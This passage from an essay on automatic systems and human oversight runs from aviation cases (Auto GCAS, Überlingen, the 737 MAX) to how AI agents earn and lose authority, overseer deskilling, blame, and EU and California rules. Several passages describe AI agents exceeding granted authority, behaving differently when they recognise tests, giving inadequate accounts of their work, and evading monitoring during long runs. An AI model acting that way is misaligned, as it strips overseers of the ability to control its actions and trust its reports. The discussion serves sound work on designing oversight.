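*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed Auto GCAS with NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, and the Air Force put it into service in 2014. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the fourth confirmed save, of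 a pilot who had passed out and could not have responded to any warning.

By August 2020, the system had saved nine F-16s and ten pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and includes the developer's own estimate that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The nine saves up to 2020 amount to about 1.5 a year, compared with 2.6 accidents a year in the earlier period, but the number of F-16s and the way they flew also changed. The count of saves also leaves out any needless pull-ups. Still, each save is strong evidence for the system, because an aircraft seconds from the ground with an unresponsive pilot would very likely crash without it.

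### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if two are in danger of colliding, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. According to Inagaki, the instruction typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and crews should respond within five seconds. TCAS doesn't fly the aircraft, and a crew may disregard an instruction they are sure is wrong.

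The controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller couldn't see what TCAS had advised, and he repeated his instruction.

German investigators later found that the rules on combining TCAS with air traffic control were incomplete and partly contradictory. An earlier warning came in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. After Überlingen, international rules made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says the opposite.

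One reason to give TCAS precedence over a controller is that it has better information about the last few seconds before a possible collision. Another is that it coordinates its instructions to the two crews, so each crew's manoeuvre is safe only if the other crew also follows TCAS. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have separated. Instead, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, and two decisions that were each sensible on their own together led to a collision. A rule that everybody knows can therefore prevent accidents even if the controller is sometimes right and the machine wrong.

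### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose rise more easily when it was already high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down whenever a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

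On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with the switches on his control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it back down. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor and the missing guidance among the causes.

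The crew could have stopped it with two switches near the throttles, which cut off the motor that moves the stabiliser. A different crew had used them the evening before, when the same fault appeared in the same aircraft. But nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause, and the bad reading also set off a stall warning and false speed and altitude alerts. American investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly, without testing how they would respond with all those alerts active. Pulling back on the control column also didn't stop MCAS, although on earlier 737s it had stopped automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser.

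By the time an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the cut-off switches. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but the aircraft was already flying very fast with its nose down, and the forces on the tail made the backup hand wheel too heavy to turn. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. So the secrecy can't explain both accidents. An override that works only if the crew use it early isn't much help while they are still trying to understand the problem.

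American regulators let the aircraft return to service in 2020 with a redesigned MCAS. The new version compares the two sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

### What separates the three systems

| | Auto GCAS | TCAS in 2002 | MCAS before the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
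| **What it does** | Pulls up from the ground | Tells crews to climb or descend | Pushes the nose down |
| **What it relies on** | Position, predicted path and a terrain map | Signals from the other aircraft | One angle sensor |
| **When it acts** | When a pilot could hardly still recover | 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point | Whenever the measured angle is too steep |
| **Who has precedence** | The pilot, if she overrides it | Unclear | Unclear to crews who didn't know of it |
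| **How people can override it** | Directly | By flying differently | By cutting off the motor early enough |

All three have a narrow function, so a narrow function can't be enough to make an automatic action safe. But it does make the other conditions easier to meet, because a manufacturer can test one manoeuvre 1,670 times and a pilot can learn when to expect it.

Reliable sensing probably matters most when the machine acts directly, as the take-off example suggests. The consequences of a false trigger also matter. When a fighter pulls up needlessly, it usually just flies higher than its pilot wanted for a few seconds. But pushing an airliner's nose down needlessly soon after take-off brings it closer to the ground, and MCAS did this again each time the crew recovered.

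A machine that takes over only when a person could no longer succeed will less often overrule someone who was right. MCAS didn't wait for that point. It kept acting despite the pilots' corrections, so the crew and the software moved the same control surface in opposite directions. Inagaki describes a similar conflict in the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in Japan. The pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then tried to land without cancelling it. The autopilot countered his downward push with a stronger command to climb, until the aircraft stalled.

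Three systems can't show how much each condition contributes, because they differ in many other ways. The MCAS redesign changed the sensing, the repetition and the override at once. But Überlingen is good evidence that which instruction takes precedence can matter by itself, since TCAS had given both crews instructions that would have kept the aircraft apart.

### How much of this applies to learned agents?

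An AI agent with a broad task meets few of these conditions. It may read files, change settings and send messages within a single job, so a developer has no single manoeuvre to test 1,670 times. Its judgement that an action is urgent or harmless is also a prediction from text, much closer to a reading from Boeing's single sensor than to one from a terrain map. An overseer may not know where the agent fails, so she can't easily approve its emergency actions in advance.

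The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on the same difficulty in aviation, and EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by their relationship with the people who use them. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can decide and act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA therefore doesn't require a person to have the last word over every action. It asks developers to declare the conditions in which a system will operate, show that it performs safely there, and give people a workable role that includes override and recovery. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether people could realistically perform their expected role when something goes wrong.

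The detailed specifications that EASA proposed in November 2025 cover only the first two levels, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on Level 3, including operations in which the person is somewhere else or not present at all, and took comments until 12 August. So European guidance on the systems closest to an unattended agent is still a proposal. Even those systems would have a declared area of operation, which an agent with broad access to a company's server usually lacks.

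Amy Pritchett, an engineering professor, argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that most autonomous systems can't recognise their own limits and call for help, which leaves the supervisor waiting for something to go wrong. The redesigned MCAS has a simple version of this ability, because it turns off when its two sensors disagree. A language model has no second sensor of that kind, and a second model that checks its work may miss the same errors.

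A company can still give the last word to a small, conventional program that limits the agent. On the administrator's server, such a program could enforce the rule that one copy of every archive must remain by comparing two copies byte by byte before allowing a deletion. The program would do one narrow job using a direct measurement, and a needless refusal would waste only disk space. It would protect the old billing records even if the agent and the administrator were both wrong in thinking that a duplicate existed.

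If the administrator hasn't answered when the disk is ten minutes from full, a program could also gain an hour by deleting log files that the company has already copied elsewhere. Deleting logs takes seconds, so the program can leave the decision to her for nearly the whole four hours. It would be unreasonable to let it delete archives on the same trigger, because the amount of free space doesn't show which archives matter.

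The program should also stop if she reverses what it did. Otherwise, she might restore a folder of logs she needs to investigate a fault, and the program might delete them again because the disk is nearly full. She would then be in roughly the same position as the Lion Air crew, correcting a machine that keeps repeating an action when she doesn't know which setting causes it.

Overriding the archive check needs to take some deliberate effort. If she can dismiss the refusal with the button she uses for routine approvals, approval fatigue will probably lead her to dismiss it without thinking. But if she has to find a setting she has never used while the database is about to stop, she may be too late. The program could instead state that it has found no other copy and ask her to type the archive's name. That would take a few seconds and make it hard to delete the billing records by habit.

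## What evidence justifies giving an agent more authority?

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with strict approval requirements, and the people responsible for it relax them as it proves reliable. An administrator might require her approval for every deletion in the first month, let the agent delete log files without approval in the second, and let it move archives without approval in the third. The requirements for the most harmful and least reversible actions should be relaxed last, and some may never be relaxed.

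Adjusting an agent's authority as evidence accumulates is sensible in principle, since a fixed arrangement will eventually waste either the agent's ability or the overseer's attention. But somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a good track record is often weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the agent has deleted 3,000 files without a mistake. If every action has the same chance *p* of failing, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of *n* actions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

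*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n*

If an agent completes 3,000 actions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 divided by 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An agent that failed more often than 1 in 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of such a good record. The true rate could still be 1 in 1,100 or 1 in a million.

| Actions without a failure | Failure rates ruled out | Time needed at 20 actions a day |
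|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% | Half a day |
| 100 | Above 3% | 5 days |
| 900 | Above 1 in 300 | 45 days |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 4 years |

In an earlier example, it was worth checking a deletion whenever the chance of a mistake was above 1 in 300. To drop the check with this much confidence, the administrator needs 900 clean deletions. The agent deletes enough log files to reach that number in a month and a half. If it deletes only two archives a year, reaching 900 would take 450 years, so ordinary work won't give her enough evidence about archives. She would have to test the agent on copies of the server, or make the deletions reversible so that she needs less evidence.

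An agent can still earn more authority after a failure, but it needs a longer record. After one failure in *n* actions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so it would take roughly 4,700 actions with only that one failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

The company also has to count refused proposals as failures. If the administrator blocks eight in ten harmful proposals and the company counts only the damage, the agent will look five times as safe as it will be once its actions no longer need her approval. The company will also miss some failures. If it discovers only one harmful action in ten, 3,000 apparently clean actions rule out only harmful-action rates above 1 in 100.

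Another problem is that the agent with the best record may only have been lucky. Suppose a company tests 20 agents on 3,000 actions each, and every agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each action. On average, one agent will finish without a failure, and the company may promote it even though it is no better than the others.

### When the record doesn't carry over

The formula is valid only if future actions resemble past ones. If 2,990 of the agent's 3,000 clean deletions were log files and ten were archives, the record rules out only failure rates above 26% for archives. The total is nearly irrelevant to the overseer's most important decision, which is whether to trust the agent with archives.

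Even on the same task, an agent may not give the same result twice. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) had models turn ordinary questions into database queries, running each of 42 tasks three times. Depending on the model, the answers disagreed on 38% to 74% of the tasks. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, propose replacing the model's reasoning with a fixed script for work it has done often. A guard checks whether the script can handle each request and sends the rest back to the model.

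The scripts gave identical results all 456 times that Weber and Taneja repeated a request. But the guard wrongly accepted 2.6% of naturally reworded requests and 26% of requests chosen to lie near the edge of what the script covered. A record built mostly on typical requests would have understated the guard's error rate near that edge by a factor of about ten. Consistency makes an agent easier to audit but not necessarily correct, because a script also repeats any mistake exactly.

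A track record is weaker evidence when failures cluster. Suppose the 3,000 actions took place in 30 sessions, and a misunderstanding at the start of a session tends to spoil everything that follows. The administrator then has closer to 30 independent results than 3,000, which is only enough to rule out failure rates above about one session in ten. Updates can also shift an agent's mistakes to tasks where users had learned to trust it, so the record has to be rebuilt for each new model.

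The agent may also behave differently when it can tell someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises 95% of tests and never oversteps in those, but otherwise oversteps once in 100 actions. Only 150 of 3,000 test actions would show its ordinary behaviour, so it would have about a 22% chance of a perfect score. In its next 3,000 actions at work, it would overstep about 30 times.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the company's flagship model, warns in a note added six days after publication that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI asks readers to consider the test results together with the failures that remain, the evidence that the model can recognise evaluations, and the limits of its monitoring.

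The administrator can reduce this problem by gathering evidence from real jobs. She could review a random sample of the finished jobs, without telling the agent beforehand which ones she will choose, while the server delays the agent's deletions for a few days. This works only if she can recognise a bad deletion.

### Success half the time

Developers can also test an agent's competence before anyone uses it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. Most of the tasks are self-contained software jobs that a program can score. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

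In November 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Its 80% horizon on the same set of tasks was only 27 minutes, nearly 11 times shorter.

A 50% success rate can be useful to someone who checks the work. Suppose an agent attempts ten jobs that would each take a person five hours, and half the results are wrong. If an administrator can check each result in half an hour and does the five failed jobs herself, she spends 30 hours instead of 50. If she doesn't check, she saves all 50 hours but has five wrong results and doesn't know which they are.

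Even an 80% success rate is far below what she would want for deletions. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to a 99% success rate gives a task length of about seven seconds. METR didn't design the curve to estimate rare failures, so that number shouldn't be taken literally, and nobody can use the curve to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 actions.

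Newer models have much longer horizons. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, revised its tasks and put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and 20 minutes, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. METR also didn't consider the figures it published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The test therefore can't reliably measure the best models, and a company can't use it to estimate how they would do on a job that takes a person a week.

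Time horizons also don't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. An agent that fails half its jobs by stopping and explaining the problem may be safer to leave unsupervised than one that fails a tenth of them by deleting the wrong files.

### Staying within the authority granted

Suppose an administrator tells an agent to free disk space by deleting only log files. The agent notices duplicates in the backup folder, confirms that other copies exist, and deletes the duplicates too. Nobody loses any data, and the disk has more room than she hoped for. The agent showed competence, but it took authority she hadn't given it. If she counts the job as a success, she may respond by giving the agent more authority.

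She therefore needs separate records for competence and for staying within authority. The second record should include only occasions when the agent could have overstepped. Three thousand log deletions in a folder that contains nothing else provide almost no evidence of whether the agent stays within its authority. If the agent tries to touch other folders and the server refuses because the agent's account lacks permission, she should count the attempt as a failure even though it did no damage.

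A competent agent can still behave in ways its developer doesn't want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was clearly competent, having disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. But while a limited group of staff used it under monitoring, OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour that its tests before deployment hadn't captured, and paused access.

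During the pause, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines a session as a whole instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small number of earlier sessions with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. It judged everything they missed to be low in severity and restored limited internal access.

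In July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions it replayed or how many have taken place since restoring access, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on how often circumvention occurs. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may behave differently each time a session is replayed, and it both built the safeguards and graded the results. Still, it restored only limited access under monitoring, which requires much less proof than a public release would.

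In the second decision, by contrast, OpenAI shelved a model. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also found the model's accounts of its own work inadequate.

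That second shortcoming affects all the other evidence. If an administrator builds a record from the agent's own reports, it will be only as accurate as those reports. She needs logs that the server writes and the agent can't edit.

Because OpenAI hasn't published the bar or the model's score, outsiders can't judge whether the bar is right. The decision does show that a developer can treat staying within scope as a separate requirement that even a highly capable model can fail. OpenAI has a similar requirement for internal use. Before its own staff may use GPT-6 Astra or a similar model, OpenAI runs an alignment evaluation that can block the model.

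### Do overseers stay competent?

As an agent gains authority, its overseer gets less practice, and Bainbridge warned that skills fade without practice. Some of the best recent evidence comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. One measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

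Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find adenomas. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the system was introduced. The share in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, equivalent to 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. Sánchez (2026) includes this result in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

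The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had already done more than 2,000 of these examinations. They were surprised that the rate fell more in centres where it had started higher. Chance could explain part of that pattern, because a centre that happened to have an unusually good few months would probably have fallen back anyway.

The study was observational and compared two periods in which other things also changed, so it can't show that AI caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have found less because they were rushed or tired. Sánchez considers the evidence that relying on AI harms performance too limited to show how large or lasting the effect is.

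*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often they found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres.

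| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically reliable change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, especially since some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. But a lasting loss as large as the one in Poland, where the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%, looks unlikely. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher.

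The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade some time after people stop using AI. If so, people who supervise agents are in the worse position, like the Polish doctors. An administrator whose agent loses its authority has to do the work herself the same day, before she has had time to readjust.

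Endoscopy is only loosely comparable to her job. Endoscopists still carry out every examination themselves, whereas an overseer may go months without doing the task, so she could lose more of her skill. Finding growths on a screen is also a different skill from remembering which archives matter. Sánchez recommends measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI. A company could similarly have the administrator carry out one clean-up a month without the agent, and could plant a few bad proposals among the agent's requests. If she misses more of them than she did a year earlier, the company shouldn't rely on her to catch the mistakes of an agent with wider authority.

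### When to withdraw authority

In Weber and Taneja's design, a person has to authorise each increase in a script's autonomy, but a decrease needs no authorisation. This usually makes sense because reducing autonomy needlessly wastes some time, while reducing it too late may mean losing the billing records. It would be a mistake where the agent's work is urgent, as it might be during an attack on the server.

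Their system withdraws a script when the guard detects a problem, when the script keeps disagreeing with the older method running alongside it, or when the pattern of requests shifts. It also treats moving to a new model as a demotion. For the administrator's agent, the company could agree on rules like these in advance:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The agent acts outside its authority, or tries to | Requires approval at once, even if nobody suffered any harm |
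| The agent causes an irreversible loss | Requires approval at once for that kind of action |
| Small, reversible mistakes become too frequent | Requires approval when they reach a number set beforehand |
| The supplier replaces the model, or the agent gets new tools or tasks | Requires approval until the agent has a new record |
| The logs stop working, or the reviewers stop paying attention | Limits the agent to reversible actions |

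When an agent oversteps, the administrator should withdraw the authority before investigating why. She may find that her instruction was unclear, but she could give another unclear instruction within minutes, and the agent could overstep again.

The threshold for withdrawing authority should be higher for small mistakes, because even a good agent makes some. Suppose the company accepts one reversible mistake in 1,000 actions. If it withdrew authority after the first mistake, it would do so in about 63% of periods of 1,000 actions, even if the agent was no worse than that. If it waited for the fourth, it would wrongly withdraw authority in only about 2% of such periods. If the true rate rose to 1 in 100, the fourth mistake would come after about 400 actions on average. Restoring four log files is a nuisance, but a threshold of four would be far too high for archives.

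A decline in the reviewers' attention is harder to detect. Weber and Taneja propose recording how long reviewers take, how often they refuse a proposed change, and how often they open the evidence. The system stops admitting new scripts without supervision if approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence, and nobody has refused anything for three months. As with permission prompts, a low refusal rate alone would prove little, but a reviewer who never opens the evidence can't be checking it.

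Withdrawing authority also requires someone or something that can take over. Weber and Taneja's system checks that its fallback method still runs before it gives a script any work. Similarly, before giving the agent more authority, the company can confirm that the administrator can still do the job and has the access and time for it. If she can't, the company will be reluctant to withdraw the agent's authority, even when the trigger for doing so is clear.

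Overseers can also restore authority in stages. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back certain larger training runs while it set higher safety and security requirements for them, and restarted one on 28 August. The administrator could similarly let the agent delete logs again before letting it move archives.

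Restoring authority requires new evidence. Tests based on the original failure are necessary, but if the developer has used them to train the agent, passing them may show only that it has learned those cases. Weber and Taneja keep about a quarter of their test cases hidden from the process that generates new scripts. The administrator could similarly keep a few awkward archives of her own as tests and never send them to the supplier.

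## Who should answer for the outcome, and should people keep some decisions regardless of accuracy?

If the agent deletes the only copy of the old billing records after the administrator approves the command, the log will record that she approved it, but not that the file name gave her no clue to the contents or that her manager chose to give the agent an account that could delete archives. The company can then easily conclude that she was careless.

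*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a moral crumple zone as a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the nearest operator.

### The safety driver in Arizona

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency, an arrangement called management by exception. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the driver.

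American accident investigators then reported that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking that would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's system disabled that braking whenever the system was driving.

The driver was partly to blame, since police concluded that she had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She might have prevented this death by watching the road. But people who monitor a mostly reliable machine predictably lose attention, and Uber had turned off a safeguard that could have compensated for this. Punishing only the driver would not have made later test cars any safer.

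Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had traced them to the software, and the press blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Her article is about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and a few chosen cases can't show how common the pattern is.

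A reasonable test of an overseer's responsibility is whether a careful person with the same information, time and authority would have prevented the harm. By that test, the administrator is hardly to blame for the billing records. Holding overseers responsible gives them a reason to read what they approve. But fear of blame won't help her judge a file from an uninformative name, so it may only lead her to refuse more deletions, including harmless ones.

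### Asking for oversight without providing the means

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that most users of AI agents are badly equipped to oversee them. Developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost none of the tools they need to do it. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe and following a plan that may change as the agent works. In practice, they may not even be able to find out why the agent chose a particular tool.

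Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent. If tired users tend to approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the training will favour such summaries, and the next version will be harder to review. The paper doesn't show that this has happened. Its claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is also stronger than the evidence on lost skills supports, since the two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results.

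One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. That difference is real, but people could still adapt.

Their remedies include having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, rotating them between tasks, and giving the job to people who don't benefit from approving. A company could also plant errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. After an accident, a company could also use the results to blame a reviewer, even though the planted errors were meant to test the arrangement.

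### Can a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

A company can defend its agent by pointing out that a person approves every deletion. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments use the same defence. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and related documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

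Green's first criticism is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often override the advice of software that estimates a defendant's risk, usually to detain someone it recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

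Green's second criticism is that a human reviewer makes a flawed system seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, and the court's concerns about errors and bias still apply to one that can.

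The reviewer also becomes a convenient person to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing any use of an algorithm in a decision. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police. For other uses, he would divide the work between people and the algorithm based on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs.

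| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |

If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to test whether they can, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval before a department uses surveillance technology.

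Oversight has some good defences. Reviewers don't always fail, and Green himself cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Whether a judge was wrong to detain someone also depends partly on considerations that a risk score leaves out, although this hardly excuses treating defendants with equal scores differently by race. And approving a system in advance can't replace a person who looks at each case, because a screening tool that passed every test can still misjudge a family months later.

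Green accepts that algorithms need some human oversight, so the main disagreement is about who has to prove that a reviewer helps. He puts the burden on the agency, which seems right because the agency can test this before it exposes anyone to the system.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act reflects a more optimistic view of human oversight. It sets special requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those used in decisions about hiring and dismissal. An agent that only cleans up an ordinary company's server would probably not count as high-risk.

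In the version in force since July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
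- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The first requirement comes close to a legal duty to help overseers learn where a system fails. The second is weaker, because being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. A developer might try to meet this second requirement with an on-screen warning.

Either consent or exception could satisfy the article, but neither does so automatically. Exception fits the requirements to override and stop a system, provided the overseer has enough time to act. A stop button wouldn't have helped PocketOS during a nine-second deletion, but a 48-hour recovery period would have let someone reverse it. Consent gives the overseer time, but an approval prompt may still not satisfy the article if she can't tell from it what the command will do.

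The article does require human consent in one case, which is that nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a public place, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, this requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception could cover the kind of police work in which Green found some of the worst failures.

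*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the article largely as things overseers should be able to do. On that reading, an inspector would need to check whether people actually notice and correct errors, not just whether the product has a stop button.

These duties don't apply yet, because EU lawmakers postponed their start from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

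### California's law on dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which will require human involvement in decisions to discipline or dismiss workers from 1 July 2027. Under the Act, as quoted in National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

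National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that checks time cards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer can't use the software's finding to dismiss the employee.

The wording may allow a much weaker review. The reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data behind the output "or other relevant" information. If she looks only at the time cards, she will find that the employee really was absent and may confirm the mistake. The Act also doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that the software's score was only one factor among several and didn't need to be corroborated. Green's objection to bans on "solely" automated decisions, that a token human role may be enough to avoid them, applies here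 too.

The Act gives employees some help in challenging a decision. If the employer relied primarily on the system, it must tell the employee so in writing, confirm that a person corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the data the system used.

Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that version would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected contractors as well as employees.

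### Why keep a decision that a machine makes better?

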